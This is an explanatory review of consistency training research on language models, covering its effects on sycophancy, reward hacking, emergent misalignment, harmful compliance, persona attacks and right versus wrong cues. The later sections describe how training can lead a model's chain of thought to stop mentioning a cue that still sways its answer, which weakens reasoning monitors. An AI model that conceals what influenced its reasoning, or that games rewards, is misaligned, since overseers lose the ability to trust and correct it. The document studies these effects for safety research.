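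In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah trained models to respond with the instruction present as they had responded without it. Across three models and three harmful datasets, misaligned responses fell to near zero when the instruction was restored and stayed near zero without it. Paraphrased and indirect triggers also became less effective. Gautam and Shah describe this as sealing a leaky backdoor. The effect of BCT therefore depends on whether a model's fault appears in its clean responses, not just on whether it has one.

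The results for emergent misalignment may follow the same rule. Africa and Mani had induced the misalignment using only the cued prompts, which added that the user was willing to take significant financial risks. The model's responses to the clean versions may therefore have stayed safer and provided better training targets.

Sycophancy fits the rule less well. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The cued prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so copying the clean response should have reduced sycophancy. The two prompts also end in different words, which leaves few corresponding positions to match. The training may have taught the model something other than to ignore the user's claim.

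Methods that work on activations can fail even when the model's clean responses are sound. Gautam and colleagues also studied Gemma-3-27B, which writes increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. BCT brought frustration close to zero, but ACT and two related methods, which match attention patterns or the outputs of other internal components, made highly distressed replies more common than before training.

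### Instruction tuning and harmful requests

Whether consistency training increased sycophancy also depended on the starting model. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Africa and Mani compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B across the five label-generation methods.

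| Average change, in points | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

They conclude that feedback training protects strongly against the increase in sycophancy. That would reassure developers who apply consistency training to finished assistants, though some apply it before feedback training. But the comparison may reflect the behaviour of one base model more than that of base models in general. Across the five smaller models, the label-generation methods raised sycophancy by an average of about 4 points. The 19.8-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B accounts for nearly all of that, so the average change in the other three models, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS, must have been close to zero.

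Consistency training also affected behaviour outside the four faults. StrongREJECT measures compliance with forbidden requests from 0 to 1. Higher scores are more harmful according to the main text and the figure caption, although one passage in the appendix describes them as safer. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. The induced fault became rarer in 46.5% of runs while harmful compliance rose.

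The final score is still low, and the starting score may be misleading. A narrowly fine-tuned model can score near zero because it refuses or because its answers are useless, so some of the increase could come from the model regaining its ability to answer. Even so, a developer who measured only reward hacking would have missed the increase.

### Repairing faults first and testing afterwards

Africa and Mani advise developers to use supervised training or human feedback to correct stable faults, such as sycophancy, before consistency training. They also recommend searching for misbehaviour after consistency training as well as before it, especially at a new model size. They warn against treating a larger number of candidates as a safeguard.

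The order of the first two steps makes sense for any method that trains a model to copy its own responses, whatever caused the sycophancy result. But developers can only repair faults they already know about. Testing afterwards is more dependable advice, because none of the proposed explanations predicted the direction of every effect.

It is unclear how far the results apply to natural faults. A habit learned from a thousand examples, or from 20, may be easier to disturb than one that developed over a model's whole training. Greedy self-training removed some reward hacking without targeting it, which could mean that the induced fault was fading anyway. Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the first phase failed to produce a fault, and dropped a fifth fault because they could rarely induce it.

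Language models judged many of the responses, so judging errors could affect the measured rates. Africa and Mani rescored 75 emergent misalignment runs with five different cut-offs, and misalignment became rarer in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off. The choice of cut-off therefore mattered little in those runs, though the share that improved is well above the share for any label-generation method in the main results.

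They did not test scheming or deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. They expect such behaviour to be coherent and goal-directed, and on their account consistency training is more likely to strengthen faults of that kind.

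## Ignoring a cue even when it is right

A model can satisfy a consistency objective by ignoring every cue, but some cues are right. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason to choose B but may know the subject well. Training the model to answer as though that sentence were absent also teaches it to ignore what the user knows.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a cue, 45% when a cue names a wrong answer and 90% when it names the right one. If consistency training works perfectly and doesn't change the answers the model gives without a cue, all three figures become 70%. The effect on overall accuracy then depends on how often the cues are right. The table compares the original model with the consistent one and with a selective model, which ignores wrong cues but still benefits from right ones. All the numbers are invented.

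| Model | 80% of cues wrong | Half of cues wrong | 80% of cues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, follows many cues | 54% | 67.5% | 81% |
| Consistent, ignores all cues | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Selective | 74% | 80% | 86% |

Ignoring cues improves accuracy only when fewer than about 56% of them are right. A test that contains only wrong cues can't detect the accuracy lost by ignoring right ones, because the consistent model and the selective one both score 70% on it.

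### Right cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones

Gupta and colleagues report that the studies that introduced BCT, ACT and RMCT tested these methods only with wrong cues. In October 2026, they tested right cues too. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data with each of the three methods and with attention consistency training (AttCT), Gautam and colleagues' attention-matching method.

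The training data contained 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggested answer. The suggestion was right for 239 of them, or 20%. The models replied with a single letter and no reasoning, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before they answer.

Gupta and colleagues measured the influence of wrong and right cues separately:

- Harmful-cue following is how often a cue for a wrong option makes the model choose that option, counted over the questions it gets right on the clean prompt.
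- Helpful-cue following is how often a cue for the correct option makes the model choose it, counted over the questions it gets wrong on the clean prompt.

They call a method selective if it reduces how often the model follows harmful cues by at least 5 percentage points, and reduces how often it follows helpful cues by no more than half as much. The table shows the results on 400 new questions, averaged over six wordings of the cue and four positions in the prompt. The last column is the proportional fall for helpful cues divided by the proportional fall for harmful cues.

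| Model and method | Fall in helpful-cue following | Fall in harmful-cue following | Ratio of falls in points | Ratio of proportional falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 38.4 points | 30.4 points | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, ACT | 30.9 | 25.2 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 28.0 | 21.2 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 41.6 | 37.7 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| Llama, BCT | 14.6 | 4.1 | 3.55 | 2.30 |
| Llama, ACT | 24.7 | 18.6 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
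| Llama, AttCT | 23.2 | 17.1 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Llama, RMCT | 47.3 | 38.0 | 1.24 | 0.84 |

No method selectively reduced the influence of wrong cues. In percentage points, the models' rate of following right cues fell more than their rate of following wrong ones, but it also started higher. The proportional falls were nearly equal except for Llama with BCT, where the fall was larger for right cues, mainly because BCT barely reduced how often Llama followed wrong ones.

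The two measures use different questions, and a model is probably easier to sway on questions it gets wrong. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong cues on the same questions, using only those the model answered wrongly without a cue both before and after training. The cue came before the answer options and named either the correct option or another wrong one. BCT reduced how often Gemma followed the right cue from 62% to 6%, and the wrong cue from 57% to 5%. ACT reduced Llama's rates from 66% to 18% for the right cue and from 57% to 15% for the wrong cue. Across all methods and both models, the fall for right cues ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the fall for wrong cues.

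This comparison is demanding because it uses questions on which the model has shown little knowledge. Before training, the models followed the right cue only slightly more often than the wrong one, so they may have had little basis for telling the two apart. Being selective was easier in the first comparison, where a model could have kept its own answer when it was confident and followed the cue when it was unsure, without judging the cue itself. Consistency training did not produce that behaviour either.

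The training data help to explain why. Even when the suggestion was right, the BCT target was the model's own answer to the clean prompt, which was often wrong. The target contradicted 144 of the 239 right suggestions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Ignoring the cue also minimizes the other methods' objectives. Gupta and colleagues chose learning rates by a score that rewarded resisting wrong cues and answering clean prompts accurately, but not following right cues. This could have favoured models that ignore right and wrong cues alike, but the pattern also held at neighbouring learning rates.

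They recorded their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of 27 scored outcomes matched. They correctly predicted that every method would reduce helpful-cue following in every training run, on both models. The ratios and the same-question test were exploratory additions. Several of the other outcomes fell within the margin of error, so the count of 14 is weaker evidence for the main finding than the results themselves.

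Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to reasoning models. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's. Afterwards, the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

### Cues after the answer options

Training always placed the cue before the question. Gupta and colleagues moved the same cues to three other places to test whether resistance depended on that position. The table shows the share of harmful-cue following that training removed at each position. A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

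| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
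| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

ACT and AttCT removed almost all harmful-cue following at the trained position and almost none at the end of the prompt. The exception is Llama trained with RMCT, whose reduction was only 23 points smaller just after the options than before the question. Gupta and colleagues had predicted a gap of at least 30 points for every method. Gemma's RMCT results after the options also look good, but mostly because the model prefers the letter D.

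Cues placed after the options influenced the models more even before training. The original Gemma followed 49% of wrong cues placed before the question and 88% of those at the end of the prompt. To control for this difference, Gupta and colleagues compared only combinations of wording and position that the original model had followed at similar rates. In this comparison, ACT still reduced how often Llama followed harmful cues by 82% when they came before the options and by 17% when they came after. New wordings made little difference for most methods, so the models seem to have learned to resist suggestions in a particular place, however they are worded.

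These models process text from left to right, which may explain part of this. Each token can be influenced only by earlier ones, so a cue before the question can change the activations at every word of the question, and ACT trains the model to correct those activations. A cue after the options doesn't change them, but it can still influence the few tokens that follow it, including the position where the model gives its answer.

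Training reduced helpful-cue following less when the cue came after the options, at the end of the prompt, but mainly because it had little effect there on following either kind of cue. In a few cases, helpful-cue following fell by less than half as much as harmful-cue following. For Gemma with ACT, it fell 0.29 times as much, but ACT had removed only 9% of harmful-cue following at that position.

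### The attention heads that carry the cue

Consistency training could make a model resist cues by removing the mechanism that carries them to the answer or by weakening its effect. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which independently draw information from earlier tokens. Gupta and colleagues had previously found a small group of heads, already present after pretraining, through which cues influence the answer. "Reader" heads attend to the cued letter from the position where the model will answer, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect to the answer. For the new study, the team selected seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama.

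To see whether the trained models still relied on these heads, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, as Irpan and colleagues had done with the residual stream:

1. Find a question that the trained model answers correctly without the cue but answers with the cued wrong letter when the cue is present.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the selected heads' activations at the answer position.
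3. Run the cued prompt, replacing those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the model now gives the correct answer.

Patching the selected heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue errors, depending on the model and method. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the original models, the selected heads accounted for similar shares, 82% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. The errors that remain after consistency training therefore still depend largely on the same heads.

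The test covers only questions where the model still follows the cue. If training had disabled these heads for some questions, the model would answer those questions correctly and they would drop out of the sample. Patching the remaining errors therefore cannot show how training corrected the others. Most of the remaining errors also came from kinds of cue not used in training. For Llama with RMCT, only five involved the trained cue.

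Gupta and colleagues studied the corrected errors by copying attention weights from a trained model into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the selected heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. These two methods seem to reduce what reaches the heads, leaving the heads available to other cues. BCT gave a similar result in Gemma, but in Llama, copying the layers after the heads reproduced 25% of its corrections. The test does not work for RMCT because its adapters also change other types of weights.

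Attention patterns offer weaker support for the same explanation. In Gemma, the reader heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue on questions that ACT or AttCT had corrected, and at most 2% less on questions where the model still followed the cue. This difference disappeared when the researchers included other kinds of cue.

If the mechanism survives, later training might restore its influence. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions, and all of them followed the trained cue more often afterwards. The original models did too. Their rate of following harmful cues rose from 49% to 59% in Gemma and from 56% to 70% in Llama. After subtracting that increase, Gupta and colleagues found no clear loss of the resistance gained from consistency training.

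### Training targets that depend on the cue's correctness

An obvious remedy is to stop training the model to reject correct cues. Gupta and colleagues tried this in two ways, both based on BCT.

Bayes-BCT adjusts the target as if the cue came from someone who is right with probability r. If p₀(a) is the original model's probability for option a on the clean prompt and K is the number of options, the new target follows

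$$P(a)\propto p_0(a)\times\begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a question with four options, a cue for B and r = 0.8, an unsure model with 50% on A, 30% on B and 10% on each of the others gets a target of 84% B and 12% A. A confident model with 94% on A and 2% on each of the others gets a target of 77% A and 20% B. In principle, these targets teach a model to use the cue when it is unsure and mostly resist it when it is confident.

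Gold-gated BCT uses the answer key to choose training targets. It keeps the model's clean answer as the target when that answer is correct. When the clean answer is wrong and the cue is right, it uses the correct answer instead. It drops questions where both are wrong. In the remaining questions, the target therefore matches the cue exactly when the cue is right.

Two further variants change the training. One spreads the training cues over all four positions, following the original BCT recipe, in which Chua and colleagues varied the cue position. The other, response-only BCT, computes the loss on the response alone, as Irpan and colleagues did. The main BCT runs also trained the model to reproduce the prompt, mixed in general instruction data and used a tenth of the learning rate. A control run trained on the BCT targets without any cue. The table shows each version's reduction in helpful-cue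 and harmful-cue following, in points, with increases shown as negative figures.

| Training | Gemma, helpful | Gemma, harmful | Llama, helpful | Llama, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 14.6 | 4.1 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 | 3.6 | −5.2 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 | 22.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| BCT with varied cue positions | 66.8 | 53.4 | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| Response-only BCT | 65.2 | 56.5 | – | – |
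| BCT targets without cues | 16.9 | 16.2 | −8.7 | −18.6 |

Models trained with Bayes-BCT or gold-gated BCT followed right cues more than models trained with BCT, but they also followed wrong cues more. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that in Gemma, each method would reduce how often the model followed wrong cues at least half as much as BCT did, and how often it followed right cues at most half as much. Both methods met the first condition but not the second.

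The assumed reliability may partly explain the result for Bayes-BCT. The targets use r = 0.8, which assumes the cues are right 80% of the time, but the cues in the training data were right only 20% of the time. That is slightly worse than random guessing on a question with four options, so a model that learned the cues' true reliability would have little reason to follow them.

The failure of gold-gated BCT is harder to explain, because its targets are always correct. From the published counts, about 690 of the 1,213 questions would remain for Gemma, and the target follows the cue in 239 of them. The model therefore had many examples of both following and rejecting the cue. It had fewer cued examples than in ordinary BCT, and Gupta and colleagues did not retune the learning rate, so more data or better tuning might produce a stronger result. Still, correcting the targets was not enough in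 this setting.

Varying the cue's position made training more effective against harmful cues at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, the reduction in following these cues rose from 18% to 93%. In Llama, a 21% increase became a 55% reduction. But the model also ignored correct cues in more positions, and Gemma's accuracy on clean questions was 37%, compared with 45% before training. In Llama, the reduction for harmful cues placed before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

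Response-only BCT reduced how often Gemma followed harmful cues at the end of the prompt by 85%, even though all its training cues were at the start. Training with cues in one place therefore does not have to make the effect depend on position. This variant differed from the main BCT runs in several ways, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The variant was no more selective than the others.

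### Rewarding correct answers when half the cues are right

Reinforcement learning can reward the correct answer whether or not the cue agrees with it. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models this way on questions with two options. Each prompt included a claim about which option most people preferred, such as "90% of people believe option X is better", and that option was correct half the time. These models reasoned before they answered, unlike those in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

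A correct answer earns 1 point, and a properly formatted response earns 0.1. If the cue is wrong, the model earns another 0.5 for choosing the correct answer and loses 0.5 for choosing the cued one. If the cue is right, the model earns no bonus for a correct answer and loses 0.3 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues withheld the bonus in this case because rewarding agreement with right cues might teach the model to follow all cues.

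They argue that the best policy under this reward ignores the cue. Their numbers actually favour a slight distrust of it. Let p be the model's probability that the cued option is correct. Leaving out the formatting reward, the expected rewards are

$$\text{cued option: } p-0.5(1-p),\qquad \text{other option: } 1.5(1-p)-0.3p$$

The cued option is the better choice only when p, the model's confidence in it, exceeds 0.61, so a model that is 55% sure of it should choose the other one. This bias against the cued option arises because a mistake loses 2 points when the cue is wrong but only 1.3 when it is right. Many implementations of this kind of training rescale the rewards within each group of responses, which would largely remove the bias, but the paper's formula omits that step.

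The results show no general distrust of cues that are right. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 432 test questions from subjects not used in training. The expert claims, such as "Research shows X is correct", were not used in training either.

| Cue | Training | No cue | Right cue | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | Before | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Majority claim | After | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
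| Expert claim | Before | 77.0% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Expert claim | After | 84.4% | 87.9% | 75.6% |

The result for majority claims is close to the selective behaviour that consistency training failed to produce. After training, a right claim still raised accuracy 7.5 points above the model's accuracy without a cue, while a wrong claim lowered it by only 1.1 points. Before training, the two effects were 6.8 and 6.9 points.

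The method transferred less well to expert claims. Accuracy improved by 2.5 points with a wrong claim but by 7.4 points without a cue, so the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong expert claim grew from 3.9 to 8.8 points. Wang and colleagues instead report the share of answers that stay the same when a wrong expert claim is added, which rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. Both results can be true because the trained model had more correct answers to lose.

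Part of the overall gain may have little to do with cues. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 77.0% on clean test questions, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.3%. The larger model may have had trouble finishing or formatting its responses, which reinforcement learning could correct. In a separate test with correct expert endorsements, accuracy without a cue did not rise (77.3% before training and 76.7% afterwards), while accuracy with the endorsement rose from 84.7% to 89.3%. These percentages would fit a test of 150 questions, in which case the gain with the endorsement is seven questions. A model that followed every expert would also do well on this test, so the result shows only that training did not make the model reject correct experts.

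The balance of right and wrong cues in training affected what the model learned. When Wang and colleagues trained only with wrong majority claims, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 63.6% to 84.2% under a wrong claim but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% under a right one. The model had apparently learned to avoid the option named in the claim, even when that option was correct.

*Treat Bias as Noise*, a version of the work listed by ICML, describes the aim as teaching models that cues are unreliable, rather than teaching them to follow or reject cues. With two options, a cue that is right half the time carries no information, so the training does not reward a model for learning which sources to trust. To teach that skill, a developer would need cues of differing reliability and some sign in the prompt of which cues are more reliable.

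The comparison with consistency training is also uneven, because this method needs an answer key for every training question. Gold-gated BCT used one too and failed, which suggests that how a model learns from correct answers may matter as much as having them. Gupta and colleagues cite related evidence from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), who found that preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, can teach a model when to accept persuasion. In a benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026), supervised training on the same targets did not teach this. No study has compared all these methods on the same models and questions, with the models allowed to reason.

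### Biographical facts that change the model's persona

Context can also influence a model without suggesting an answer. Gautam and colleagues studied prompts that list facts about a person without giving the person's name. Each fact is harmless by itself, but together they can lead the model to speak as that person. If the facts describe a dictator, the model can express the dictator's views.

Gemma-3-27B was trained on 200 questions preceded by facts about Hitler. The target was the model's own response to the same question without the facts. It was then tested on 44 personas, including historical tyrants, fictional villains and benign cultural figures, with up to 32 facts in the prompt. A language model judged whether Gemma answered as the person described and how safe each response was.

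BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the personas and kept its responses safe when the figure was benign. MLP consistency training (MLPCT), which matches activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, also stopped persona adoption but made responses worse in the benign cases. AttCT partly protected against persona adoption without making those responses worse, and ACT's effect varied between personas.

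A model that refuses to speak as Hitler is clearly safer, but BCT and MLPCT had the same effect for harmless figures, even though training used only facts about Hitler. A user who supplies facts about Gandhi to hold an imagined conversation with him means them as an instruction, but the training teaches the model to ignore such facts. The two measures don't show whether the model would still use the facts to answer an ordinary question about the person.

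The position of the facts mattered here too. Gautam and colleagues report that none of their methods withstood a version of the attack that put the facts after the question. Gupta and colleagues point to another result in the same study, from a model trained with BCT to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers. That training made the model more resistant to the persona attack when the facts came before the question, but less resistant when they came after.

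## How a model stops mentioning a cue that still affects it

Consistency training rarely removes a cue's influence completely, and the attention heads that carry that influence stay in use. Gupta and colleagues had their models reply with a single letter, so their experiments could not show whether a model that reasons before answering would mention a cue that still affects it.

Developers care about this because they use the chain of thought to oversee models. A person or an automated monitor reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer does not reveal. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI systems but say it is becoming less reliable. They cite OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier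 models. They also cite OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A training method that makes a model omit an influence from its reasoning weakens this oversight, even if it also improves the model's answers.

### What the BCT loss penalizes

BCT trains a model to reproduce, token by token, a response that the original model wrote without seeing the cue, so that response can't refer to the cue. In the invented example below, the question is which planet has the shortest day. Option A is Mars, option B is Jupiter, and the user's cue points to A.

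| Response to the cued prompt | Cue changes the answer | Response mentions the cue |
|---|---|---|
| BCT target: "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, faster than the others. The answer is B." | No | No |
| Before training, cue followed: "The user thinks it is A. Mars is small, so it could well turn fastest. The answer is A." | Yes | Yes |
| Before training, cue rejected: "The user thinks it is A, but Jupiter turns once in about ten hours. The answer is B." | No | Yes |
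| After training, cue concealed: "Mars is small, so it turns fastest. The answer is A." | Yes | No |

Suppose that before training the model begins its response with "The user" 40% of the time, "Mars" 30% and "Jupiter" 30%, and treat each opening as one token. The target begins with "Jupiter", so this position adds −ln 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss. The gradient update raises the score of "Jupiter" and lowers the score of each other opening in proportion to its probability, so the score of "The user" falls by a third more than the score of "Mars".

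The size of that push does not depend on what the model would have written next. After writing "The user thinks it is A", the model might have rejected the suggestion or followed it. BCT makes both responses less likely, including the one that mentions the cue and still gives the right answer.

At each later position, the model predicts the target's next token after reading the target's earlier tokens rather than its own. By the time it reaches the answer letter, it has read that Jupiter turns once in ten hours. It might then give B a probability of 98% even with the cue in the prompt, so the letter adds only 0.02 to the loss. Training therefore mostly affects the earlier points where the reasoning could mention the cue or turn toward the cued option. The targets also contain no examples of recovering from a bad start, so if the trained model still begins with "Mars is small", it has practiced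 leaving out the user's opinion but not abandoning that argument.

### Concealment is not the minimum of the loss

At the exact minimum of the BCT loss, the trained model responds to the cued prompt just as the original model responded to the clean one. It therefore never mentions the cue, and it chooses the cued option only as often as the original model did without the cue.

In that case, an explanation that leaves out the cue is accurate. Chua and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if a reader can use it to predict correctly how the model will behave on related inputs. If the reasoning doesn't mention the user's suggestion, a reader would expect the same answer without the suggestion, and at the minimum of the training loss that expectation is right. This is why they present BCT as a way to make reasoning more faithful.

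Unlike collapse under a live target, concealment does not minimize the loss in BCT. It must therefore come from training that stops short of the minimum or generalizes unevenly to new prompts, which reduces mentions of the cue more than its influence. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

Mentions of a cue could plausibly fall more than its effect on the answer. Models tend to refer to a user's opinion in a few stock phrases, so a small change in the model could suppress these references on many questions at once, whereas the cue can affect the answer through a different argument on each question. The habit of not discussing extra text in the prompt might also carry over to a new kind of cue, even if resistance to that text does not.

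### Verbalization after BCT

The original BCT study gave an early hint of this, but its counts don't show a clear effect. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses and found mentions of only two kinds of cue. For a suggested answer, the original GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue in 4% of responses, the model trained on clean prompts in 4%, and the BCT model in 0%. For an argument in favour of a wrong option, the figures were 4%, 14% and 6%. The responses covered several models, cues and datasets, so each percentage probably rests on a few dozen responses at most. GPT-3.5 also mentioned cues so rarely that BCT had little to suppress.

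In June 2026, Imran and colleagues tested directly for concealment in two open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before every answer. They trained each on 2,048 cued prompts with BCT targets, mixed with the same number of ordinary instruction-following examples.

Every training cue was an argument for a wrong option, which another language model had written. The prompt introduced it as someone else's argument and asked the model not to let it bias the answer. The test used that cue and five others:

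- a user's suggested answer
- an irrelevant fact about one option
- an earlier answer planted in the conversation
- example questions with wrong answers
- example questions in which a black square marks the correct option, followed by a test question in which it marks a wrong one

The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, on which neither model scored above 20% without a cue. The training questions were much easier. Imran and colleagues think this difference explains why BCT reduced cue following less than it had in the original study. The smaller reduction also suits a test for concealment, because a model can conceal a cue's influence only if some influence remains.

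For each question x, they sampled one response to the cued prompt and one to the clean prompt. Let b(x) be 1 if the cued response gives the cued option and 0 otherwise, and let u(x) be the same for the clean response. The towards-bias switch rate over a set of questions X is

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;b(x)-u(x)\big)$$

The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the cued option with the cue but not without it. The verbalization rate is the share of the cued responses to those questions that contain any text that would make no sense if the cue were absent. If a model switches on 200 of 500 questions and mentions the cue in 120 of those 200 responses, its switch rate is 40% and its verbalization rate is 60%. A fall in the verbalization rate after training is treated as evidence of concealment, or "obfuscation".

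BCT substantially reduced the verbalization rate in both models, on the training cue and on average across the five unseen cues. It also reduced switching on the training cue in both models. On the unseen cues, switching fell significantly in Llama, but GPT-OSS's average switch rate did not change significantly even though its verbalization rate fell.

GPT-OSS is the clearest case of uneven generalization to unseen cues. BCT significantly increased switching when the cue was a planted earlier answer, the only one of the six cues that uses more than one turn of conversation. Imran and colleagues say this increase is the main reason the model's average on unseen cues did not fall, so BCT may have reduced the influence of some other unseen cues.

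They repeated the experiment with a mixture of two training cues, the argument and the wrongly answered examples. BCT again substantially reduced verbalization on the training cues and, on average, on the unseen ones. In both experiments, they combined results from models trained at three learning rates rather than picking the most favourable one. They calculated error bars as if the responses were independent, but the three models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

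### The control trained on clean prompts

None of the BCT targets mentions a cue, so training on thousands of them could make the model mention cues less often, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Imran and colleagues trained a control on the same kind of response but with the clean prompt as input. The control's verbalization rate stayed close to the original model's. The drop in verbalization therefore came from pairing a cued prompt with a response that ignores the cue, not from fine-tuning on cue-free text alone.

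The loss explains why the control had so little effect. On a clean prompt, the original model gives almost no probability to a sentence such as "The user thinks it is A", because the user hasn't said so. The target omits the sentence, but the loss has almost no probability to remove. When the prompt contains the cue, the sentence becomes likely, and the loss lowers its probability.

The control does not address problems with the verbalization rate. BCT changes how often the model switches its answer, which changes the set of responses the rate covers. The control, however, leaves switching near its original level on most unseen cues.

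### Chance switches and a changing set of questions

A model's responses are random samples, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Some switches toward the cued option would therefore happen without any influence from the cue. These switches could be common on hard questions, where the models often guess. If a model ignores the cue and guesses evenly among four options, it has a ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, chance of giving the cued option on the cued prompt but not on the clean one.

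Training can lower the verbalization rate even if the model remains just as likely to mention a cue that sways it. This can happen when training reduces the switches caused by the cue but not those that occur by chance. Suppose 40 of 100 answers switch before training, 32 because of the cue and 8 by chance. If the model mentions the cue in 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, the verbalization rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%. If training then reduces the switches caused by the cue to 8 and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 8 out of 16, or 50%.

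Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rates mix influence with chance, and they also report the rate of switches away from the cued option. Subtracting this from the towards-bias rate removes some of the noise. For any question,

$$\max(0,\,b-u)-\max(0,\,u-b)=b-u$$

so the difference between the two rates equals the rise in how often the model gives the cued option when the cue is present. They found that switches away were rare compared with switches toward the cue in both models, which means that much of the switching reflects real influence. This correction works for the switch rate but can't identify which individual responses switched by chance, and the verbalization rate needs that information.

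The RMCT results also make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole fall in verbalization under BCT. RMCT reduced Llama's average switching on unseen cues about as much as BCT did, but it didn't significantly reduce verbalization on any of them. If a larger share of chance switches had caused the fall under BCT, verbalization should have fallen similarly under RMCT.

Even without chance switches, training can lower the verbalization rate by changing which questions are in the switched set. Suppose a model switches on 100 questions and mentions the cue on 60 of them. Training then corrects 50 of those 60 answers but only 10 of the other 40. The verbalization rate falls from 60% to 25% (10 of the remaining 40) because training mostly corrected answers that mentioned the cue. The model has not stopped mentioning the cue on any question where it still follows it, and the number of answers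 that follow the cue without mentioning it has fallen from 40 to 30.

Comparing the same questions before and after training, using only those where the answer switches both times, would reduce this problem. Drawing many responses per prompt would also separate the cue's influence from chance. If the cued option rises from 5% to 60% of responses to a question, the cue very likely caused the rise. Imran and colleagues instead suggest fixing the random seeds and making the computation exactly repeatable, but they left that for later work.

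Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a test that is less sensitive to chance. They asked each question twice, each time with a cue for a different wrong option, and counted the model as influenced only if it followed both cues. A model that guesses evenly among four options would be counted as influenced 6% of the time, compared with 19% under a test that only requires it to switch to the cued option when a cue is added.

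### What a monitor would notice

Imran and colleagues use a deliberately lenient definition of verbalization. In the planet example, "the suggestion about Mars is interesting" would count, even though it does not say that the suggestion affected the answer. They note that the measure probably overstates what a monitor would notice if it did not already know about the cue.

This affects the rate both before and after training. The fall in the rate overstates the harm to oversight if BCT mostly removed vague references that no monitor would have used, but it could greatly understate the harm if BCT mostly removed clear statements such as "I chose A because the user suggested it".

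Turpin and colleagues applied a stricter standard to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the later study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each response explicitly mentioned the cue and used it as a significant part of the reasoning. A response that reached its conclusion independently and only then noted that the cue agreed did not count. The researchers trained Llama with BCT on two kinds of cue and tested it on five others. Among responses influenced by a cue, the share that met the standard fell from 8% to 4%.

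The direction of the difference agrees with the later results, but the evidence is weak. The share of responses influenced by the cues had fallen to 2.5%. If the test used each of the five cues once on all 1,000 questions, that leaves about 125 influenced responses, and 4% of them is five, so the difference could be due to chance.

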